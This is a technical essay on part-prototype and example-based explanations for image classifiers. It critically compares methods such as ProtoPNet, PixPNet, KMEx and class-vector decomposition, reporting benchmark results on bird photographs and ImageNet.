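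Ma and colleagues penalise balls with large radii, because a large ball would mix unrelated patches, but a ball that is too small may contain no patches. In one version with 202 prototypes, a starting radius of 4.0 left only 61 balls with any training patch inside, and removing the empty balls reduced accuracy from 85.4% to 81.5%. With a starting radius of 4.5, 188 balls contained patches and accuracy stayed at 85.2%.

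In an online study with ten photographs, participants saw explanations for the network's two highest-scoring species and had to say which one it had predicted. They were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with ProtoPNet, where guessing would give 50%. The improvement is statistically significant. More patches wouldn't necessarily solve the compression problem, because if all the patches in a ball shared the same faint JPEG traces, a viewer would probably attribute the match to something more visible.

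### What lies outside the box

A grid cell can depend on pixels outside the box drawn around a match, although the box suggests that the pixels inside it produced the score. All the pixels that can influence a cell form its receptive field. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues calculate in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) that in most of the encoders used for part-prototype networks, the average receptive field is the entire photograph. The smallest average, in a VGG19 network, is about 70% of the photograph.

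A pixel that can influence a score may matter very little in practice. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured how much the pixels outside a prototype's box can matter. For every test photograph in CUB-200-2011, they took the prototype with the strongest match and drew its box. They then altered only the pixels outside the box to lower the match as much as possible. If the box contained everything relevant, neither the score nor the position of the box would change.

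The tests covered ProtoPNet and three of its successors. ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree, ProtoPool shares them among species, and TesNet projects patches onto prototype vectors instead of measuring distances. The shift of the box is the fraction of the old and new boxes' combined area that lies in only one of them.

| Network | Drop in score | Drop after remedy | Shift of box | Shift after remedy |
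|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 1.7% | 24.0% | 8.5% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 1.7% | 27.7% | 20.7% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 8.4% | 31.8% | 30.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 0.1% | 16.0% | 9.0% |

ProtoPNet's strongest match weakened by almost a quarter, and its accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%, even though the highlighted part of the bird did not change. These are worst cases, because the benchmark searches for the most damaging change. Ordinary variation in the background would probably matter less.

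Sacha and colleagues found that TesNet stayed about as robust when they removed the special terms from its training. They therefore suspect that its figures are low because projection onto a direction makes the scores harder to disturb than distance to a point does. No experiment changed the measure alone, so this explanation remains tentative.

The remedy in the table has two parts. During training, the network processes every image a second time with everything outside the box blacked out, and is penalized if the prototype's scores change. Random rectangles of the training photographs are also covered with grey or noise. The combination does not reduce ProtoPNet's accuracy, although the second pass adds about 40% to the training time. ProtoPool hardly benefits from the remedy.

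Carmichael and colleagues change the architecture instead. Their PixPNet cuts the encoder off at an earlier layer, where each cell depends on fewer pixels, and calculates exactly which pixels those are. Accuracy on birds is 75.3% when the average receptive field covers 9.7% of the photograph, rising to 79.8% when it covers 52.5% and 80.1% when it covers 70.4%. The most accurate version reaches 81.8%, but its receptive field covers the entire photograph, so it loses the localization the design was meant to provide.

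The smallest of these fields also yields more consistent prototypes. One measure counts a prototype as consistent if it marks the same labelled bird part in at least 80% of the photographs where that part is visible. By this measure, 66.9% of PixPNet's prototypes are consistent, compared with 24.9% of ProtoPNet's. But slight noise in a photograph changes which part a prototype marks more often in PixPNet than in ProtoPNet.

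Better visualisation can help without changing the network. Prototypical Relevance Propagation traces a similarity score back through the layers to individual pixels, instead of stretching the 7 by 7 map. To compare such methods, Carmichael and colleagues started with a random image and restored the original's pixels in order of their importance in each heatmap. With a good heatmap, the similarity score should quickly return to its original value. The table shows the share of pixels that had to be restored before it did.

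| Shortened encoder | Receptive field | Receptive-field map | Relevance propagation | Stretched map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 15.4% | 4.1% | 25.4% | 96.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 69.8% | 72.8% | 100% | 97.8% |

The receptive-field map has a built-in advantage, because restoring all the pixels in a cell's receptive field must restore the cell's score. Even so, the stretched map that ProtoPNet uses does badly with both encoders. With the ResNet-50, no method finds a small set of decisive pixels, so a better map can't make up for an encoder that mixes information from most of the photograph.

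### Whether the best matches settle the prediction

ProtoPNet's complete score sheet for one species has 4,000 entries, a similarity and a weight for each of the 2,000 prototypes. PixPNet reduces these to ten scores by adding up only the species' own prototypes' scores, without weights. Those ten scores determine the species' logit, but the prediction also depends on the logits of the other 199 species. In practice, a viewer sees only the few best matches.

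Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) ask in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* whether those matches are enough to guarantee the prediction. Their example is an invented network that uses five prototypes to distinguish emperor penguins from royal penguins. The table lists the head's weights and the similarity scores for two images.

| | Emperor beak | Emperor neck patch | Black back, white belly | Royal beak | Royal crests |
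|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for emperor | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight for royal | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Scores, first image | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Scores, second image | 6 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 2 |

The first image gets 47 points for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts a royal penguin. An explanation that shows only the best match would show the royal beak, with a score of 8. The second image has the same best match with the same score, but it gets 137 points for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts an emperor penguin. The two images would therefore get the same explanation despite their different predictions.

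Soria and colleagues call an explanation sufficient if every input that fits it receives the same prediction. To find one, they add matches in descending order of score and check the worst case after each addition. The scores not shown can be anything from zero to the lowest score shown. In the penguin example, two matches are enough. If the royal beak scores 8 and the emperor neck patch scores 3, the other three prototypes can score at most 3. The worst case for the prediction is a score of 3 for the emperor beak and for the back and belly, and 0 for the royal crests. That gives 81 points for emperor and 95 for royal, so royal wins in every case. Although the second match counts towards emperor, it belongs in the explanation because it limits how high the remaining scores can be.

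Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets and found that a sufficient explanation needed an average of 8.8 matches for handwritten digits, 24.9 for cars and 239.3 for birds. They take ten matches as the standard ProtoPNet explanation, and only the digits averaged fewer. They conclude that nearly all of these standard explanations are misleading.

That conclusion is somewhat too strong. We can't tell from an average above ten how many individual explanations need more than ten matches. The worst case may also combine scores that no photograph could produce. If so, fewer matches would be enough. And a viewer may want to know the main evidence for a prediction without needing proof that nothing could outweigh it. But a display of the best matches can't support the statement "this is a royal penguin because it has a royal beak" if the beak alone isn't enough to determine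 the prediction.

A second method by Soria and colleagues builds an explanation by collecting pairs of a grid cell and a prototype, and uses the known distances between prototypes to bound the scores of the pairs it leaves out. It needed 671 pairs on average for correctly classified birds but all 98,000 for misclassified ones, so an unusually long explanation could serve as a warning that the prediction is wrong.

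### How the 2025 evaluations rate these networks

Researchers have no common standard for comparing part-prototype networks, and several papers from 2025 propose one. *Tell me why* (2025) tests these networks on FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds with exact labels for every part. The paper measures whether a prototype keeps marking the same part, whether it still does so when the image contains noise too faint to see, and how large the explanations are.

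*From Confusion to Clarity* (2025) introduces ProtoScore, which averages several measures into a single score. It assumes that prototypes should resemble real data and represent the whole dataset, so it excludes methods that place prototypes near the boundary between classes. Because it evaluates prototypes in the latent space, it is also unsuitable for detecting the problem in the compression experiment, where two patches were close in that space for a reason nobody could see.

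Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, offer the broadest set of measures, with 22, of which 13 are new. They apply them to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, which reads similarity scores directly from the encoder's output without storing separate prototype vectors. Besides birds and cars, they test on animal photographs whose backgrounds differ between training and testing, which shows whether prototypes respond to the animal or its surroundings. They describe part-prototype networks as "not yet reliable enough to use for AI-assisted decision-making". This judgement motivated their study and rests on earlier findings that people struggle to guess a network's prediction from its explanation.

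Elhadri and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a review of 53 papers published between 2019 and 2025. They write that part-prototype networks have not become a competitive alternative to post-hoc explanation, mainly because of the quality and number of the prototypes. A small set of prototypes is easier to understand, but a larger set lets the network learn more meaningful ones, and nobody knows how to find the best number. In medical images, many prototypes are irrelevant to the diagnosis, and few correspond to a single part. The number of papers in the review rose until 2023 and then fell. Elhadri and colleagues suggest that gaps in their search may explain part of the decline, but that the difficulty of the open problems may also have slowed research.

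## Finding prototypes in a trained network by clustering

Part-prototype networks need special training, so they can't explain a classifier that is already in use. The simplest way to explain such a classifier with examples is to search its training data, which requires no prototypes or retraining. The encoder turns the input and every training photograph into latent vectors, and the search finds the photographs whose vectors are closest to the input's. These are the photographs that the network represents most similarly to the input.

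### Retrieving the nearest training cases

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) finds, at every layer, the 75 training images whose latent vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the input's. For each candidate class, it counts how many of these neighbours, over all layers, have a different label. A low count means that the training data support the class. To decide whether a count is low, the method compares it with the counts for several hundred labelled images set aside for this purpose. It predicts the class with the most support.

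The neighbours can suggest why a network made a mistake. In an example from Papernot and McDaniel, a ResNet trained on ImageNet classified a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". The ten nearest basketball images at the last hidden layer showed seven black and three white players, with a ball in the air that looked much like the football. This suggested that the ball had influenced the prediction. When the researchers cropped out the ball, the prediction changed to "racket", and the nearest racket images showed white tennis players on green lawns.

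The crop is better evidence than the neighbours of what the classification head relied on. Many of the basketball players in the neighbouring images had a ball, an arm position and white clothing in common with the photograph, and distance in the latent space doesn't show which of these the head used. Papernot and McDaniel also searched only among images of the predicted class, so the neighbours would have been basketball pictures whatever the reason for the prediction. The crop shows that something in the removed area mattered, although they accept that skin colour may have contributed too.

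The method shares an encoder with the network but makes its own predictions, so its neighbours may support a different class from the one the network predicts. On ordinary images of digits, house numbers and traffic signs, the two had accuracies within 0.3 percentage points of each other. But on digits altered by a standard attack, the network classified 0.7% correctly and the neighbour method 94.4%, so they disagreed on at least 93.7% of the images. This is an extreme case, because the attack was designed to fool only the network.

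### Weighting the search by the classification head

Ordinary distance treats all the numbers in a latent vector alike, but the network's head gives each its own weight. *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* (Kenny and Keane, 2019) therefore compares contributions. In a network with a single linear head, a contribution is a latent number multiplied by its weight for the predicted class. If a latent space has two dimensions with weights of 3 and 0.1, a difference of 1 in the first dimension changes its contribution by 3, while the same difference in the second changes its contribution by only 0.1.

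| | Latent vector | Distance from input | Contributions | Distance between contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (2, 2) | | (6, 0.2) | |
| Case A | (2, 5) | 3 | (6, 0.5) | 0.3 |
| Case B | (1, 2) | 1 | (3, 0.2) | 3 |

Case B is closer in the latent space, but case A is closer in its contributions to the prediction. For networks with several layers after the encoder, Kenny and Keane estimate these contributions with DeepLIFT, which traces a class score back through the layers.

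In *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, Keane and Kenny (2019) define a twin system as a neural network paired with a separate module that works from the same data. The network makes the predictions, and the module retrieves cases to explain them. Their survey found 21 such systems, the earliest from 1999.

Kenny and Keane also measured agreement, the share of test items for which the retrieved cases lead to the class the network predicted. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, agreement with one network was 81.1% using the nearest case by latent vector and 99.7% using the nearest case by contributions.

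Some of this agreement comes from the set-up. Kenny and Keane removed the training images that the network misclassified, although the ranking of the methods barely changed when these images were kept. They also calculated each image's contributions for the class that the network predicted. All images classified as cats are therefore weighted for "cat", which may bring them closer together regardless of what they show.

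Their experiments on tabular data, such as census and bank records, allow a rough check. In four yes-or-no tasks, the network had only one output, so the prediction could not affect which weights the method used. Using contributions still raised average agreement from 0.95 to 0.98. In three tasks with more than two classes, it raised average agreement from 0.86 to 1.00. The weighting therefore helps even without the shortcut, but the shortcut may partly explain the perfect scores in the tasks with more classes. Kenny and Keane suggest instead that the extra weights in a head with several outputs separate the classes better.

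Agreement on the class does not show why the network chose it. In one of Kenny and Keane's examples, a network classifies a handwritten 6 as a 0, and the three nearest cases are zeros that look like sixes. These cases make the mistake seem reasonable, but only retraining the network without such zeros could show that they caused it. Kenny and Keane therefore regard their explanations as closer to justifying the output than to describing how the network reached it. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) make a stronger claim in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, where they take the agreement as evidence that the twin has captured the network's decision-making.

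The cases also help only if the viewer can see how they relate to the input. According to *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025), non-experts struggle with twin systems in unfamiliar domains, particularly when the network is wrong.

### Class vectors as prototypes

A prototype represents many photographs at once, unlike retrieved cases, which differ for every photograph. Boubekki and Clemmensen prove that an ordinary convolutional network already contains, in a formal sense, one prototype per class. They define a self-explainable model as an encoder followed by a measure of similarity between latent vectors and prototypes, and then a simple operation that turns the similarities into class scores.

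An ordinary network fits this definition if the class vectors in its head serve as prototypes, the dot product as the similarity and average pooling as the final operation. The network pools the cells before comparing the result with the class vector c, whereas the definition compares first and then pools. Both orders give the same logit, and so the same prediction, because the dot product is linear. This equality holds for any vector c, even a random one, so it can't show that c resembles a typical member of the class.

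A class vector usually doesn't lie near the latent vectors of its class, because training optimizes it to separate classes. Suppose the latent vectors of sparrows lie around (3, 1) and those of wrens around (1, 3). The head can separate them perfectly with the class vectors (1, −1) for sparrows and (−1, 1) for wrens. But the cosine between (1, −1) and the average sparrow vector is only 0.45, and no bird's latent vector lies near (1, −1).

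Boubekki and Clemmensen measured the same effect in real networks. They compared a ResNet-34's class vectors with centres found by k-means, a clustering method, using one centre per class. Each entry in the table gives a prototype's average cosine with latent vectors of its own class, then with those of other classes. STL-10 contains photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles.

| Prototypes | Handwritten digits | STL-10 | Birds |
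|---|---|---|---|
| Class vectors of the head | 0.48 / −0.05 | 0.46 / −0.04 | 0.51 / 0.00 |
| One k-means centre per class | 0.88 / 0.32 | 0.79 / 0.42 | 0.93 / 0.47 |
| ProtoPNet | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.92 | 0.98 / 0.97 |

For birds, the angle between a photograph's latent vector and its class vector is typically about 59 degrees, compared with 22 degrees between the latent vector and its k-means centre. This comparison favours the centres, since the mean of a group points in the group's general direction. A high cosine also doesn't show that a prototype is specific to one species. ProtoPNet's training produces a very different latent space, in which its prototypes point in almost the same direction as the latent vectors of every species.

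The class vectors distinguish their own species from the others about as well as the centres do, but they represent a typical bird of the species poorly. Each class also has only one vector, although a species may include males, females and young birds that look different. Boubekki and Clemmensen tried giving each class several vectors and merging their scores, but a single direction came to dominate each class.

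### Replacing the head with cluster centres

KMEx, short for K-Means Explainer, solves both problems by taking prototypes from the data instead of the head. Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*. It works in four steps:

1. Freeze the trained encoder and compute the pooled latent vector of every training photograph.
2. Run k-means separately on each class. The algorithm assigns every vector to the nearest of a chosen number of centres, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until the centres settle.
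3. Replace the head with a rule that gives a new photograph the class of the nearest centre.
4. Illustrate each centre with the training photographs closest to it.

In tests on seven datasets, KMEx's accuracy was always within 0.3 percentage points of the original ResNet-34's. Training the network and adding KMEx took 626 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 6,441 seconds for training a ProtoPNet with whole-image prototypes.

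Clustering also avoids prototypes that are not the closest prototype to any training image. Between 16% and 70% of ProtoPNet's prototypes were of this kind, depending on the dataset. KMEx had none, because k-means places its centres among the data. On photographs of faces, KMEx's prototypes covered more of a list of 40 attributes as centres were added, whereas ProtoPNet's never covered more than 32.

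Boubekki and Clemmensen later compared these methods on CUB-200-2011 and STL-10. Their study also included two versions that cluster the grid cells instead of the pooled vectors.

| Model | Birds: test accuracy | STL-10: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-34 | 79.1% | 86.1% |
| KMEx | 78.6% | 85.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 66.4% | 72.7% |
| Cell clusters, last block | 75.2% | 85.5% |
| Cell clusters, last three blocks | 52.8% | 77.9% |

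KMEx loses half a percentage point on each dataset. The 12.7-point gap between the original network and ProtoPNet on birds is less informative, because Hoffmann and colleagues' version of ProtoPNet did much better with the same encoder, reaching 79.6%. Differences in training or in how the photographs were prepared probably explain much of the gap.

The cell-based versions assign each cell to its nearest centre and predict the class that receives the most cells. Neighbouring cells assigned to the same centre form a segment, such as a bird's head, which the viewer sees beside a similar segment from a training photograph. The encoder has four blocks of layers, and the earlier blocks produce finer grids. Adding the second and third blocks therefore gives more detailed segments, but lowers accuracy on birds to 52.8%. Boubekki and Clemmensen attribute the loss to a less distinct class signal in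 the earlier layers. For example, an edge or a patch of brown that describes part of a photograph well may also fit dozens of species.

### Explaining the encoder or the decision

Cluster centres show which photographs or patches the encoder represents similarly, but the head may not use much of what they have in common. In the example with sparrows and wrens, a photograph at (8, 6) gets the same sparrow logit as one at (3, 1), because 8 − 6 = 3 − 1. But its distance from the sparrow centre is about 7.1, so KMEx would treat it as a very unusual sparrow. That distance accurately describes the latent space, but the original head's sparrow score does not depend on it.

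K-means groups whatever the encoder represents, including features that the original head may not use. Gautam and colleagues overlook this distinction when they interpret a patch-based version of KMEx, tested on an earlier bird dataset of 6,000 photographs. Some of its centres represented background, and they concluded that the model had learned to exploit background cues. A background cluster is a reason to test for such cues, for example by replacing the background and checking whether the prediction changes.

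Boubekki and Clemmensen use the original head to connect their segments to its decision. For each cell h, they calculate h · c / ‖c‖², where c is the class vector, and average the results within each segment. The result shows how the encoder divides the photograph and how much each segment counts towards the class. This adds little approximation when only the last block is used, since the logit is also an average over the cells. For the earlier blocks, the method enlarges the coarse map and averages it again within finer segments, so the extra detail comes from the clusters, not from a new measurement of what the head used.

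KMEx does not use the original head. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that it is not strictly a post-hoc method, because it produces another model that computes its predictions differently. Whether its prototypes explain the original network depends first on how often the two models agree, and accuracy is a poor measure of that. The models' accuracies on the bird photographs are 79.1% and 78.6%, so they could disagree on as few as 0.5% of the photographs or, if they never misclassified the same one, as many as 42.3%.

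The true figure is probably near the lower end, since both models use the same latent vectors and classify nearly all the training photographs correctly. But neither paper's main results include an agreement rate for new photographs. Kenny and Keane's 81.1% for plain nearest cases on CIFAR-10 is a reason for caution, though a single training case is a less stable guide than the centre of a cluster.

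Gautam and colleagues compared heatmaps from the two models, using 100 images from each dataset. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if two heatmaps are identical. KMEx's average divergence from the original ranged from 0.09 to 0.72, and ProtoPNet's from 0.75 to 4.79. They expected KMEx to do well because most of the computation behind a heatmap happens in the shared encoder. For the same reason, the result is weak evidence that the new head classifies images the way the old one did.

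A museum with a trained bird classifier could use KMEx to make the predictions, so that the nearest centre determines each one. Accuracy would fall by about half a percentage point. If the museum kept the original head, it could run KMEx alongside it and withhold the prototypes whenever the two disagreed. Visitors would then never see prototypes of a species other than the one predicted, but agreement between the two would not prove that the original head relied on the resemblance shown.

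## Splitting a trained classification head into part-prototypes

KMEx obtains representative prototypes by replacing the classification head. Tan and colleagues keep the head and split it. For each class, they write the class vector v as a sum of a few vectors, each meant to represent a part such as a head, wing or belly:

v = p̃₁ + p̃₂ + … + p̃ₖ

The logit is the average of the dot products between v and the grid cells, so it splits in the same way. Each p̃ produces its own heatmap, the k heatmaps add up to the heatmap of v, and the predictions don't change. Choosing the split is hard because a vector of 512 numbers can be written as a sum of three others in infinitely many ways, most of which don't correspond to heads, wings or bellies.

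### From latent vectors to parts

Tan and colleagues first look for parts in the latent vectors, without using v. They run n photographs of one class through the encoder and stack all the cell vectors in a table F. Thirty photographs with 49 cells each would give 1,470 rows of 512 numbers. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates F by the product of two smaller tables:

F ≈ E P

The k rows of P are the initial parts, and E records how much of each part every cell contains. The algorithm makes the squared difference between F and E P as small as it can with no negative numbers in E or P. For example, if the parts are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), a cell (2, 1, 3) is two units of the first plus one unit of the second. Because parts can only add up, the method tends to find pieces that occur separately, such as a head and a wing. Principal component analysis lacks this tendency because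 it lets parts cancel.

The latent vectors must not contain negative numbers either. CRAFT, which factorises latent vectors to find concepts, makes the same assumption. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out that any network with ReLU activations meets it, since ReLU turns negative values into zeros. Vision transformers usually lack ReLU, so Tan and colleagues set the negative values in their latent vectors to zero before the factorisation. The parts they found in a transformer were reasonable but overlapped more than those in a ResNet-34.

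On bird photographs, three parts per species correspond to the head, belly and wing. Using five parts adds the legs and breast, and using ten adds details such as the throat and tail. A person names the parts after looking at the heatmaps, as with other automatically discovered concepts.

The next step brings in the class vector. Tan and colleagues choose the scaling factors α that bring the parts p as close as possible to v, and call the remainder the residual R:

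R = v − (α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + … + αₖpₖ)

A few parts can rarely reproduce all 512 numbers in a class vector, especially since class vectors are not closely aligned with the data. Boubekki and Clemmensen found an average cosine of 0.51 for birds. At that cosine, a single latent vector accounts for only about a quarter (0.51²) of the class vector's squared length, though several parts can account for more.

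### Sharing out the residual

To make the parts add up to v, Tan and colleagues divide R into shares r₁ to rₖ and add one to each scaled part:

p̃ᵢ = αᵢpᵢ + rᵢ

The simplest rule gives each part a share of R in proportion to its α. But this adds the same vector, at different lengths, to the head, the wing and the belly, and could pull all three away from what they represented. Tan and colleagues instead look for shares whose heatmaps resemble those of the parts:

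minimise the sum over i of ‖Norm(F pᵢ) − Norm(F rᵢ)‖², with r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ = R

Here F pᵢ lists the dot products of part i with every cell of the training photographs, and these values form the part's heatmaps. If the initial part's heatmaps are bright over heads, those of its share of R should be too. Norm rescales the heatmaps before the comparison because viewers judge them by relative brightness. The constraint therefore controls the pattern of a share's heatmap but not how much the share adds to the logit.

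Tan and colleagues search for these shares with Nelder–Mead, a general-purpose search method, using at most 100 iterations. They set the last share to whatever remains of R, so three parts of 512 numbers each leave 1,024 unknowns. Nelder–Mead would work with 1,025 trial solutions and usually replaces one per iteration, so it probably stops well short of the best split, at a point that depends on where it started.

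The final parts can also cancel one another. The initial parts could not, and that property motivated the factorisation. Cancellation becomes possible because a trained class vector v normally contains negative numbers, and wherever v is negative, at least one final part must be negative too.

### Consistency and stability on birds

Tan and colleagues evaluate their prototypes with two scores that Huang, Xue and colleagues designed for networks with built-in prototypes (*Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, 2022). Both scores use the CUB-200-2011 labels for the positions of 15 body parts, such as the eye, breast and leg. For each prototype and photograph, the procedure enlarges the heatmap, finds its highest point, draws a 72-by-72-pixel box around that point and records which body parts fall inside.

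- **Consistency**, which Carmichael and colleagues also measured for PixPNet, is the share of prototypes whose box contains one particular body part in at least 80% of the test photographs of their species.
- **Stability** is the share of photographs in which the box contains the same body parts before and after the addition of random noise, averaged over all prototypes.

The table shows the results with a ResNet-34 encoder, in per cent.

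| Network | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 53.8 | 79.2 |
| TesNet | 53.3 | 65.4 | 82.8 |
| Huang and colleagues, base version | 52.9 | 66.3 | 82.3 |
| Huang and colleagues, full version | 70.6 | 72.1 | 84.0 |
| Tan and colleagues, three parts per class | 62.3 | 79.5 | 82.3 |

Prototypes from an ordinary classifier mark the same body part far more reliably than ProtoPNet's, even though the classifier wasn't trained to have them. Tan and colleagues compare their method only with the base version of Huang and colleagues' method, which they consider the fair comparison. The full version adds two components and beats Tan and colleagues' method on consistency, but not on stability. The advantage also varies with the encoder. ProtoPool is more stable with a VGG19, at 62.7 against 56.9, and TesNet is slightly more consistent with a DenseNet-161.

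More recent networks have raised both scores, though none leads on both. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) lists a consistency of 71.2 for LucidPPN, which uses a separate model to find object parts during training, and a stability of 89.7 for PIP-Net. These figures come from other encoders, so they only roughly indicate how the post-hoc method would compare.

The best evidence for the heatmap constraint comes from a comparison on the same trained ResNet-34. Prototypes with constrained shares scored much higher on consistency and stability than prototypes with proportional shares, for every number of parts tested. With five or ten parts per class, the constrained prototypes also scored higher than the initial parts. So the constraint works as Tan and colleagues intended, and the prototypes still activate in recognisable places after R is added.

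### Accuracy on ImageNet

Tan and colleagues also applied their method to a ResNet-34 trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The accuracy stayed at 75.1%, which is guaranteed when the parts add up to v. With the same encoder, ProtoPNet's published code reached 65.5%, and a variant with deformable prototypes reached 63.4%. TesNet and ProtoPool ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics card, even with one image at a time. Tan and colleagues adapted the code by changing the numbers of classes and prototypes, so careful tuning might have narrowed the gap.

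Later prototype networks have narrowed the accuracy gap considerably. Carretero and colleagues' network reaches 76.1% on ImageNet, compared with 76.7% for an ordinary network with the same encoder. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) puts a new prototype-based head on a frozen ResNet-50 and reaches 77.86%, compared with 80.85% for the original. Accuracy is therefore a weaker reason to prefer a post-hoc method than it was in 2024, though a replacement still doesn't explain a classifier already in use.

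### Four axioms for heatmaps

Tan and colleagues also argue that their heatmaps are more faithful than those of built-in prototype networks. They follow Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023), in *Keep the Faith*, who call an explanation faithful if it satisfies a set of axioms from earlier research on heatmaps. The axioms concern attributions, the amounts of a score that an explanation assigns to individual features. Tan and colleagues use four of them and treat each grid cell as a feature:

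- **Sensitivity:** a cell has an attribution of zero if the prediction does not depend on it, and a non-zero attribution if it does.
- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the prediction.
- **Linearity:** if a model is a weighted sum of other models, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- **Symmetry:** two cells that play the same role have the same attribution.

Suppose a photograph has only three cells, and their similarities to a prototype are 5, 3 and 0. With average pooling, the cells contribute 5/3, 1 and 0, which add up to the score of 8/3. All four axioms hold because the calculation uses only multiplication and addition.

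With max pooling, as in ProtoPNet, the score is 5, but the heatmap shows 5, 3 and 0. These add up to 8, which violates completeness. The middle cell is highlighted even though lowering its value to 0 would not change the score, which violates sensitivity. Linearity also fails. If a second map has the values 0, 4 and 1, the two maxima add up to 9, but adding the maps cell by cell gives 5, 7 and 1, with a maximum of 7. Only symmetry holds, since cells with equal similarity look the same in the heatmap.

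Part of this problem comes from how ProtoPNet displays its explanations. If it showed only the winning cell, the attributions would be 5, 0 and 0, which add up to the score. Wolf and colleagues likewise find that classifying by similarity to prototypes allows faithful explanations, but that ProtoPNet's heatmaps don't provide them. They replace the heatmaps with Shapley values, which average a pixel's effect on the distance to the prototype over many combinations of the other pixels.

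Wolf and colleagues also criticize enlarging the grid to the size of the image, which Tan and colleagues do with their heatmaps. They construct a network of two convolutional layers in which the top left pixel of an image activates only the bottom right cell of the grid, so the enlarged grid would highlight the wrong corner. The axioms therefore hold for the cells in Tan and colleagues' method, but not necessarily for the regions a viewer sees.

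The axioms also hold for every possible split of v, including a random one, so satisfying them doesn't show that a prototype represents a wing. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for moderately rich classes of models, complete and linear attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour. That result probably doesn't apply to the step from cells to logit, which is a simple sum, but it does undermine the idea that satisfying axioms is enough to make an explanation informative.

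### What the residual contributes

The accuracy of 75.1% includes R. Tan and colleagues also measured accuracy on ImageNet with the initial parts alone, before adding the residual.

| Parts per class | ResNet-34 | Vision transformer | CoC-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, without R | 16.4% | 50.8% | 45.1% |
| 5, without R | 20.4% | 52.1% | 49.3% |
| 10, without R | 28.4% | 54.8% | 54.3% |
| Any number, with R | 75.1% | 76.3% | 71.9% |

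The initial parts do much better than guessing, which would be right once in a thousand times, but in the ResNet-34 they lose most of the network's accuracy. The recovery to 75.1% in the last row follows from arithmetic, because the residual would make up the difference even for three random vectors. Tan and colleagues, however, take the recovery as a sign of how important their refinement step is.

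The best scaling factors leave R orthogonal to every initial part, so a cell made up entirely of those parts would have a dot product of zero with R. Everything R adds to a logit, and therefore the accuracy it recovers, comes from the portion of the latent vectors that the initial parts don't describe.

Accuracy does not measure how large that portion is. If the logits for two dog breeds are 20 and 19.8, the initial parts could supply nearly all of both and still rank the breeds in the wrong order. The table shows that the initial ResNet-34 parts often miss what distinguishes a class from competing classes, but it does not show that they contribute little to the class's logit.

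Suppose, for example, that the class vector is v = (3, 1, 2), with a head part (1, 0, 0) and a wing part (0, 1, 0). The best scaling factors are 3 and 1, which leaves R = (0, 0, 2). For an input with the latent vector (1, 1, 1), the logit is 3 + 1 + 2 = 6, of which the scaled parts contribute 4 and R contributes 2.

| Treatment of R | Head part | Wing part | Credit to head | Credit to wing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
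| Left out | (3, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| Split evenly | (3, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| All to the head | (3, 0, 2) | (0, 1, 0) | 5 | 1 |
| All to the wing | (3, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 2) | 3 | 3 |

The splits in the last three rows all reproduce v exactly, give the same logit for every input and satisfy all four axioms. Yet one makes the head five times as important as the wing, and another makes them equally important. Shares may also be negative, so a split could credit the head with 1 and the wing with 5. Exact reconstruction preserves the prediction, but it doesn't show that the prediction depends on the named parts.

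Tan and colleagues reply that their constraint rules out most of these splits. This argument is reasonable when R is high in the same place as one of the parts. Suppose the third number in the example is high only in cells over the bird's head. R then has the same heatmap pattern as the head part, so the constraint favours giving R to the head, and "head" is a fair label for the sum. Adding R makes the part better at distinguishing species without moving it to another area of the bird.

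The argument is weaker when R responds to regions that the initial parts don't. The shares add up to R, so their heatmaps add up to R's heatmap, regardless of the constraint. If R responds to the twigs behind the bird and the initial parts don't, at least one final part must respond to the twigs. People may still label that part "head", because they choose labels by looking at the brightest area of the heatmap.

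High consistency and stability scores would not reveal this, since both depend only on where the heatmap peaks. If the head cell contributes 10 units to the logit and each of the other 48 cells contributes 1, the box lands on the head every time, although the head supplies only 10 of the 58 units, or about 17%. The scores are good evidence that a viewer will see the same body part highlighted from one photograph to the next, but they don't measure how much of the logit that part contributes.

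### Keeping the residual visible

Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, also split a class vector exactly, but they keep the leftover as a separate term with its own heatmap. They report how much of the class vector w their concepts cover:

completeness = 1 − |leftover|² / |w|²

In the example above, this would be 1 − 4/14, or about 71%. A viewer could see that the head and wing account for most of the class vector and that a sizeable remainder is unnamed.

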